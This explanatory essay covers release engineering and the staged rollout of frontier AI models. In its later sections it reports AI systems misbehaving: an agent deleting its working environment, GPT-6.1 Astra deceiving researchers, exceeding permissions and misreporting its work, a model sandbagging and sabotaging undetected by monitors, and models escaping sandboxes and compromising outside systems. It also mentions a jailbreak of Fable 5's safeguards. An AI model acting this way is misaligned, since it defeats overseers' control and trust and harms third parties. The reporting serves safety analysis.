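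Respondents estimate these figures themselves, usually by picking a range. The same person reports both speed and failures, so someone who thinks well of the team may give flattering answers to both. A third factor, such as good automated tests, could also explain the correlation. Good tests let a team deploy more often and catch more faults, so a team that copied only the frequency would miss the benefit.

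A team with a low change fail rate can still have many failures if it deploys often. A team that deploys once a week with a 10 percent fail rate has about five failures a year, while one that deploys 20 times a day with a 2 percent fail rate has 146. The second team may serve its users better if its failures are small and short, but DORA's rates don't measure severity. A deployment that slows one page for five minutes counts the same as one that destroys customers' data. The surveys therefore provide good evidence about ordinary failures but little evidence about rare, very large ones.

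### Why small releases are easier to repair

Suppose each change has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. The chance that a bundle of 20 changes contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent. The table compares two teams that each make 1,000 such changes. Both notice every fault immediately and roll back the whole release that contains it.

| | Bundles of 20 | Separate releases |
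|---|---|---|
| Releases | 50 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 20 |
| Releases with a fault | 17 | 20 |
| Share of releases with a fault | 33% | 2% |
| Changes to examine after a failure | 20 | 1 |
| Good changes rolled back with the faulty ones | About 310 | 0 |

Releasing changes separately makes faults easier to repair but doesn't prevent them. It causes slightly more failed releases, because bundling sometimes puts two faults in the same release. When a separate release fails, the team knows at once which change to reverse. The team that bundles 20 changes needs four or five rounds of testing to find one faulty change, if it halves the list each time. It also temporarily withdraws hundreds of working improvements in total, because they were bundled with faulty changes.

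The same arithmetic weakens DORA's correlation as evidence. Both teams in the table write equally good code, yet their change fail rates are 33 percent and 2 percent. Some of the difference between slow and fast teams in DORA's surveys could come from counting failures per release when releases differ in size.

Small releases also have a cost, because every release needs some testing and approval. Let F be the fixed work per release, in hours, and let n be the number of changes in it. Suppose that larger bundles also add k × n hours of delay and diagnosis per change. Then:

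cost per change = F / n + k × n

The bundle size that takes the fewest hours per change is √(F / k). If F is 40 hours and k is 0.1 hours, that is 20 changes. If the team automates its checks and cuts F to 0.4 hours, the best bundle falls to two. The team then deploys ten times as often because its checks are better, which fits DORA's finding without making speed itself the cause of reliability. For a new AI model, F may stay high because a full round of safety tests can take days. A developer can therefore sensibly release prompt changes one at a time while bundling many improvements into each new model.

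### When the small-batch argument fails

The argument assumes that a fault appears before many other changes go out. If a team releases 20 changes a day and a fault appears within minutes, engineers have only one or two changes to investigate. If the fault takes a week to appear, they have 140, and releasing the changes separately has helped little. Silent degradation often takes a week or more to appear, and the effects of separate changes can then look like one decline, as they did at Anthropic.

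Soak periods create a similar conflict. If each of the 20 daily changes has to wait 24 hours in a canary, the team will be observing about 20 changes at any time. It can give each change its own group of users, which makes each test weaker, or put them all in one canary, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure, as with a bundled release.

The argument also assumes that reversing a change reverses its harm, which is untrue if the change deletes records or exposes passwords. Suppose one change in 100,000 causes permanent damage. A company that makes 5,000 changes a year then has about a 5 percent chance of such damage each year, and one that makes 10,000 has about a 10 percent chance, regardless of how many changes go into each release. Smaller releases help only if they make reviewers more likely to spot the fault before release, or if a staged rollout limits how many users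 the damage reaches.

### What happens when AI writes the code

AI coding tools increase the number of changes but don't automatically improve the tests and reviews that follow. To keep the number of failures the same, a team that doubles its changes must halve the share that fail.

In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that every 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput and a 7.2 percent rise in instability. In 2025, greater AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

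These results seem to conflict with DORA's claim that the trade-off is a myth, because more AI use goes with both more speed and more failures. But the two comparisons hold different things constant. The groups of teams differ in their tools, habits and working conditions, and teams with good practices can be both faster and more stable. The AI estimate compares people with the same traits, environment and processes, as far as the survey can measure them, so it comes closer to showing what happens when a team speeds up and changes nothing else. On this reading, better practices can improve speed and stability together, while extra speed without them reduces stability somewhat.

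The AI estimate is also only a correlation. DORA measures adoption by asking people how much they rely on AI, how much they trust its output and how often they turn to it. It surveyed them at one point in time, so it can't show whether AI caused the instability or whether people on unstable projects turn to AI more. DORA found no supporting evidence when it tested a common defence of the trade-off, that teams with AI can fix bugs so quickly that instability matters less. Instability was still linked to worse products and more burnout, whatever the level of AI use.

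DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to calculating the return on AI tools. According to InfoQ (2026), it draws on the 2025 research, and its sample calculation assumes that AI raises the change fail rate from 5 to 6 percent, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. This planning assumption adds no new evidence about how much reliability falls, but it does show that DORA expects some loss of stability and thinks the gains can still justify it. If a company's deployments also doubled, it would have 2.4 times as many failed changes with this higher fail rate.

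### A company that doubled its output

Records from inside a company avoid some of the problems of surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before merging it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

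| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, though part of that increase may have causes other than AI. In their preferred model, which compares developers within the same month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI use. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

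The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results suggest that doubling the volume of code doesn't necessarily make it much worse quickly.

The results don't support the small-batch argument, though, because the changes became larger as well as more frequent. Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company coped mostly by having software do reviews. People still approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

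Revert rates are a weak measure of reliability. Engineers can repair a fault with a new change or switch a feature off, and neither counts as a revert. The rate also misses faults that nobody has found, and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. When the number of changes is growing fast, late reverts of old changes make up a smaller share of all changes, which lowers the rate.

The revert rate can stay flat while faults rise sharply if engineers check changes less carefully. In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 changes, 20 of which are faulty, and engineers find and reverse 10 of those. The revert rate is 1 percent and 10 faults remain. Later the company makes 2,000 changes, 80 of which are faulty, but engineers check less carefully and find and reverse only 20. The revert rate is still 1 percent, but 60 faults remain.

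The data from He and colleagues don't show that changing software faster made it less reliable. AI-written pull requests got about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and were no less likely to get a human review. But the researchers had no records of incidents or defects, and they say they cannot rule out harm to quality. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories (stores of code), so they treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. In repositories from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by an estimated 12 percent or so, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

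Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few people with many lightly reviewed changes may account for it. In a sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

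### The Amazon outages

Amazon has long been an example of safe, frequent change. It made 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, a figure that DORA says inspired its research. At that rate, even if only one deployment in a million caused a serious failure, Amazon would have one about every week.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild its working environment. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed user error. It said that an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region in China. The company introduced mandatory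 peer review for access to live systems.

A second dispute followed in March, after several failures on Amazon's shopping site, including one that lasted about six hours. The Financial Times cited an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

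The two accounts of the December disruption differ more over what counts as a cause than over what happened. The agent could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, but a person with the same permissions might have hesitated before doing so. Peer review and tighter permissions address both possible causes, so Amazon had good reason to adopt them without accepting that AI was to blame.

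A few incidents can't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. If half of a company's changes involve AI and the tools don't affect the risk of failure, there is still a 94 percent chance that at least one of four incidents involves AI. Outsiders would need to know how many changes were made with and without AI, and how many of each failed, to tell a real effect from coincidence.

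## How do developers stage the release of models with dangerous capabilities?

A canary release limits the damage from an ordinary fault because the harm falls mainly on the users who receive the change. It does less to limit harm from misuse, because one attacker can harm millions of people who have never used the model. Suppose a service has a million users, and 100 of them want help with a serious attack. A release to a random 1 percent of users has about a 63 percent chance of reaching at least one of them. With 500 attackers, the chance is 99 percent, and those left out can open more accounts. Rolling back the release also can't recover what an attacker has already copied.

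Releasing a model to a percentage of users first reduces spam and petty fraud, where total harm depends on how many people take part. When a single successful misuse could be disastrous, developers choose who gets the model, limit what those people may do with it, or give the public a version with stronger safeguards.

### Trusted users, permitted uses and safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI began checking the identity of users who wanted more cybersecurity help. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals verify themselves online, companies apply on behalf of whole teams, and researchers who need the fewest restrictions can apply for an invitation-only tier. In April, OpenAI expanded the programme from a limited pilot to what it called thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A related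 programme, Daybreak, gained two tiers in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more advanced tasks such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission.

Vetting can work far better than random selection even if it makes mistakes. In the example with 100 attackers among a million users, a random group of 10,000 contains one attacker on average. Suppose instead that 10,000 people apply for access, that 10 of them are attackers (ten times the overall rate), and that vetting rejects 99 percent of attackers. The approved group then contains 0.1 attackers on average, and the chance of at least one is about 10 percent. But an attacker can also steal an approved user's account, so a vetted tier needs strong account security.

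Developers can open a model to people they haven't individually vetted by limiting what those people can do with it. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models, its most capable for cybersecurity, for vetted organisations. But business customers outside the vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A narrow product like this gives an attacker fewer options than open access to the model would.

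Everyone else gets Claude Fable, the same underlying model as Mythos with stronger safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen for dangerous requests and answers. If they block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one.

This safety margin can affect many honest users. Suppose 100 of every million cybersecurity requests are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks inconvenienced users without improving safety.

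### GPT-2 and weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI tried a different kind of staging in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in increasing sizes over nine months. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the company feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and published the smallest version first, followed by one with 355 million parameters in May and later versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion.

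OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions, to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It found minimal evidence of misuse during the rollout, which contributed to its decision to publish the larger versions. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. One weakness of staging by size is that a small model may lack the skill that makes the larger one dangerous.

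Each step was also permanent, since OpenAI was publishing weights that anyone could copy. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can add a classifier, ban an account or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and keep running the model. But publication also lets researchers study the model and adapt it to languages with few available texts, and it prevents any company or government from cutting off the model's users.

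Staging a release through a hosted service works only while the model's weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before it planned to release the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them after 12 days. The paper also estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of models like GPT-6 Astra.

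### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld or withdrew several models whose weights they controlled. The table shows four cases.

| Model | What the company held back | From whom | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Everyone except selected partners | No general release; a safeguarded model of the same class followed after nine weeks | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
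| Claude Fable 5 | The whole model | All users | 18 full days | US export-control order |
| GPT-6 Astra | At first the whole model, then its advanced cyber skills | Most users, then unvetted users | Days for the model; access to the cyber skills was still limited in November | "Critical" cybersecurity rating |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | The public | No release by 10 November | Exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions |

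Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, explains that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model first, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

The first group was Anthropic and 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that more than 40 others who build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

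A company has a commercial reason to describe its product as too powerful to release, and most of the early evidence came from Anthropic, though there is some outside support. Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, who has used several generations of Claude to find flaws in the Firefox browser, said in November that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled his team's discovery measures compared with Mythos 5.1.

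How long a head start should last depends on how quickly defenders can fix software flaws. Suppose they fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week. Of 1,000 flaws, they fix 613 in the first nine weeks and 237 in the next nine. A longer head start still helps, but each extra week adds less protection than the one before and delays public access to the model's other uses by another week. The calculation also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

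Access has widened since April but remains selective. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that verified cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could use the model on Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

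### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had to withdraw it three days later. The US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) was testing Fable 5 about once a minute and lost access at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

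Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers.

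The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which had just lost its newest product. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process, but objected to treating one narrow bypass as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that this standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

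Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The models returned in stages, with some US organisations regaining Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June and users worldwide regaining Fable 5 on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

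The order caused a common-cause failure for customers. Fable 5 also disappeared from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so a second cloud did not work as a backup. Anthropic's other models kept running, and Willison received an error message with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8.

### Planning to withdraw a model

A developer can prepare in advance to withdraw a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for this in *Deployment Corrections*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They warned that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after release, and divided the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery.

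A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the main options from their work:

- restricting certain users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing a capability or feature
- forbidding some uses
- shutting the model down

These can be combined, but they require continuous monitoring and thresholds that the developer has set beforehand. Anthropic had no smaller correction available for Fable 5, so it had to remove everyone instead of only the users named in the order. However, building a nationality check for so many people would have been expensive and intrusive, and few developers would have expected to need one.

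Developers have since adopted several parts of the plan. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, a condition that it says hurts it with customers. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers risky. Both companies have announced round-the-clock teams to deal with new jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards).

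Thresholds are less developed. After the suspension, Anthropic and its partners began drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would probably score low on added capability. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. This threshold is so high that many serious cases are left to the company's judgement.

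O'Brien and colleagues also discuss why a company might hesitate to withdraw a model. Doing so harms the company, and a developer that acts alone may lose users to a rival with a similar model. A fallback model reduces both problems because customers can keep working while engineers repair the safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model meets this level if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a general goal.

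OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short to learn much about rare misuse, so the separate limit on advanced cybersecurity work was more important. OpenAI first let a small group of testers use the model for this work and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue. The public version refuses such work.

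In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again after a refusal. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals are therefore only one layer of protection, and classifiers also check Astra's requests and answers while OpenAI looks for suspicious accounts.

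OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the user has not authorised whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring takes significant computing power and sometimes interrupts legitimate work. The monitors read Astra's written reasoning, which is less revealing than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it asked for such behaviour, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

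On 5 November OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers, and planned to extend access to all approved Red customers within weeks. It also rated this model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The same day, it made the older GPT-5.6 Cyber available to all Red customers. The most trusted users thus get each capability before a wider group does.

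### GPT-6.1 Astra

Choosing trustworthy users doesn't help much if the model itself is untrustworthy, because it can harm even an honest customer who has passed every check. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026, but in internal tests it did not follow instructions reliably, tried to deceive researchers, and went beyond its assigned tasks.

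OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new date. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding work less often, but had not met the company's standard for staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done.

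OpenAI introduced the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the decision and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. As of 10 November, its list of releases still had no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra. Having other models to sell probably made it easier to cancel Astra, much as having a backup makes it easier to switch off a faulty machine.

### Internal use and training as stages

A model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, when a safety plan that starts with the first customer does not yet apply. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report, says an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release played the main role.

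OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's judgement after the fact, but it suggests that a model inside the company had weaker protection than the models customers used. Developers have reason to test a model without safeguards, since they need to know what it can do, but such a test needs stronger isolation than ordinary use.

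After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back a large training run until 28 August, and it still had some small experiments on hold on 1 September. It also added a behavioural check that can block a model's internal use. Separately, OpenAI has paused internal deployment of a long-horizon model, which works on a task for a long time by itself.

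To test whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a limited number of tests can't rule out rare attempts.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic introduced a check before internal use. It reviewed an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before most staff could use it, because the company worried that the model might damage its own systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the outside partners did. Internal use revealed problems in Anthropic's safety processes, and early versions took some reckless actions. A day of review can catch frequent misbehaviour but will probably miss rare faults.

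Later Claude models have done better in Anthropic's tests. The company gave them more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so these figures don't predict how often a model would escape during normal work. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested. Help Net Security reports that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

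### How much testing is enough?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

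Both accounts can be true. Automation can run a known test in hours instead of weeks, but it speeds up the search for unforeseen dangers much less. The number of days spent on testing is therefore a poor measure of its quality on its own. A better comparison would include how much expert time each model received and how many serious problems testers found late.

A second dispute that month concerned how much a developer should publish. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate report because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Spending less time on a model that adds no new danger is sensible, but without a report, outsiders have to trust the developer's judgement that the model adds none.

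Supporters of gradual deployment argue that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn from laboratory tests. Fable 5 is some evidence for this. Government agencies, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch, yet the Amazon bypass surfaced within three days of release. Frequent releases also make each increase in capability smaller, which gives users, defenders and governments more time to adapt than if a developer waited two years and then released a much stronger model.

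The argument works best when early failures are small and reversible, as with the Amazon finding if Anthropic's assessment is right. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where the first serious failure could be a disaster. A developer can release a model to trusted users first, but they will rarely behave like attackers, so the developer learns more about usefulness and accidental harm than about misuse.

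Competition makes it harder for developers to keep a promise to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, used to require the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version in February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

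The change is defensible because, if one careful developer stops while others continue, a company with weaker safeguards may release the same capability slightly later. But every developer in a close race can say that it lacks a significant lead, and then none will pause. The old promise also gave outsiders a standard for criticising Anthropic, whereas the new one depends partly on the company's view of its rivals.

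Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most cautious release of the year, although the system card states that the policy did not require the company to withhold it. OpenAI's training pause in the summer shows that a developer may stop when it sees a serious problem, even while racing competitors. Both decisions are evidence that voluntary restraint happens, but the public can't predict from them when it will happen again.

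### Who gets access first?

Restricting access to a model protects people from attackers but also keeps the model from defenders outside the chosen group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If the restricted model is only slightly more capable than the best open one, the restriction stops few attackers and mainly slows down honest researchers, but attackers gain much more from a wider release when the gap is large.

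The first partners to receive a model tend to be large companies, while a small hospital or an unpaid programmer may have the most trouble repairing their software. Giving the model to Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can help these smaller users indirectly, since millions of people use the software those organisations maintain, but it doesn't help someone who runs an unusual program that no partner has examined.

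Governments now influence who gets access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during the Fable suspension, the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept their access to the earlier Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the request of the US government. The company had told the government who the partners were, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the full system card on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

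*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a large 2021 survey of the field, proposed letting a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. The board could give access to a wider range of users and so discover more problems. It could also protect testers who fear that a developer will cut them off for publishing unflattering results. But it would need time to make decisions, and might itself favour well-known organisations. In the 2026 releases, the companies ran the vetting themselves, sometimes with the US government involved, so a defender they turned down had no independent body to appeal to.

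## How do developers decide how much slack to keep?

The best amount of slack depends on the probability of failures that may never have happened, so developers mostly rely on simpler rules. One widely used rule sets an error budget, which is the amount of failure that users will tolerate. A team that has used up its error budget stops making risky changes until the service is reliable again.

### How an error budget works

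The team first sets a target, such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget, which allows one failed request in every thousand or about 43 minutes of complete outage in 30 days. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) shows how a Google team might apply this to an online game. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except fixes for security issues and the most urgent bugs. The team must also write a postmortem for any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget, or about eight minutes of complete outage.

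Halting releases makes sense if changes cause most failures. According to Thurgood's policy, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, and Google Cloud (2018) also lists new software releases among the top causes of its outages. Google Cloud still treats a freeze as a last resort, and a freeze does have drawbacks. If engineers finish five changes each workday, a two-week freeze leaves 50 waiting, and releasing them all at once loses the advantages of small releases.

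The budget also lets a team take more risk. If the service has used only five of its 43 minutes, the team can release faster or run its machines closer to capacity. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a speaker from Google argues that 100 percent is the wrong target for almost everything, because each further gain costs far more and benefits users less. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent saves 79 hours of downtime a year. Moving to 99.99 percent saves about eight more hours, and moving to 99.999 percent saves another 47 minutes.

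The rule's effect depends largely on the availability target. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's API was available about 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. That is more than nine times the 2.2 hours that a 99.9 percent target would have allowed, but just within the 21.6 hours that a 99 percent target would have allowed.

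### Why the budget misses rare disasters

An error budget works well for small failures because they happen often enough for the team to learn from them. If a new release process doubles the number of failed requests, the budget runs out early and the team finds out within weeks.

Rare failures don't give this feedback. Suppose a service is down for five minutes in an ordinary month and also has a three-day outage once every ten years. The long outage lasts 4,320 minutes, 100 times the monthly budget. Spread over the decade, it adds 36 minutes a month, so the true average is 41 minutes and the team has almost nothing to spare. But in 119 months out of 120, the team sees five minutes of failure and appears to have 38 left. If it uses those 38 minutes to justify a smaller reserve, the long outage may become more likely without any change in the monthly figures, and the freeze will come only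 after the outage has happened.

The budget also leaves out requests that return a bad answer instead of an error. When Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025, users still got answers, so a budget based on failed requests would have stayed nearly full. A team can add a second budget for quality, such as the share of graded answers that fall below a standard, but detecting a small decline takes thousands of graded tasks. No monthly allowance makes sense for catastrophic misuse, so developers instead set conditions that a model must meet before release.

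### Making only the risky changes wait

A team can save time by sorting changes before release according to how fully it could undo each one and how many people a fault could reach.

| Change | Can the team undo it? | Who could a fault reach? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording in one feature, behind a switch | Yes, in seconds | Users of that feature | Automatic tests, then release |
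| New default setting | Yes, in minutes | Nearly all users | Canary, then gradual release |
| Database change that deletes records | Only from backups | Possibly all users | Trial on a copy, second reviewer, long wait |
| Publication of a model's weights | No | Anyone | Full risk assessment first |

Delaying a release is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. Suppose a change has a 2 percent chance of being faulty, and a day in a canary release would catch half of such faults. If a fault would destroy records worth $200,000, waiting a day prevents an expected loss of $2,000. If the team could reverse the fault within minutes and lose only $2,000, waiting prevents an expected loss of $20. If a day's delay costs $200, it is worthwhile only when the records are at risk.

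Holding only the riskiest changes can greatly reduce delay. A team that makes 1,000 changes a year and holds each for three days accumulates 3,000 days of delay. If it holds only the riskiest 50, the total falls to 150 days. Anthropic chose a rule of this kind in April 2026, when it promised soak periods only for changes that might make its models less intelligent.

A team can also limit in advance how far a failure can spread, so that fewer changes count as risky. In the Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues, 150 of the 156 serious incidents affected a single endpoint, which the researchers interpret as a sign of effective containment. The count doesn't show how much harm the other six did, and a few widespread failures can do more harm than many contained ones.

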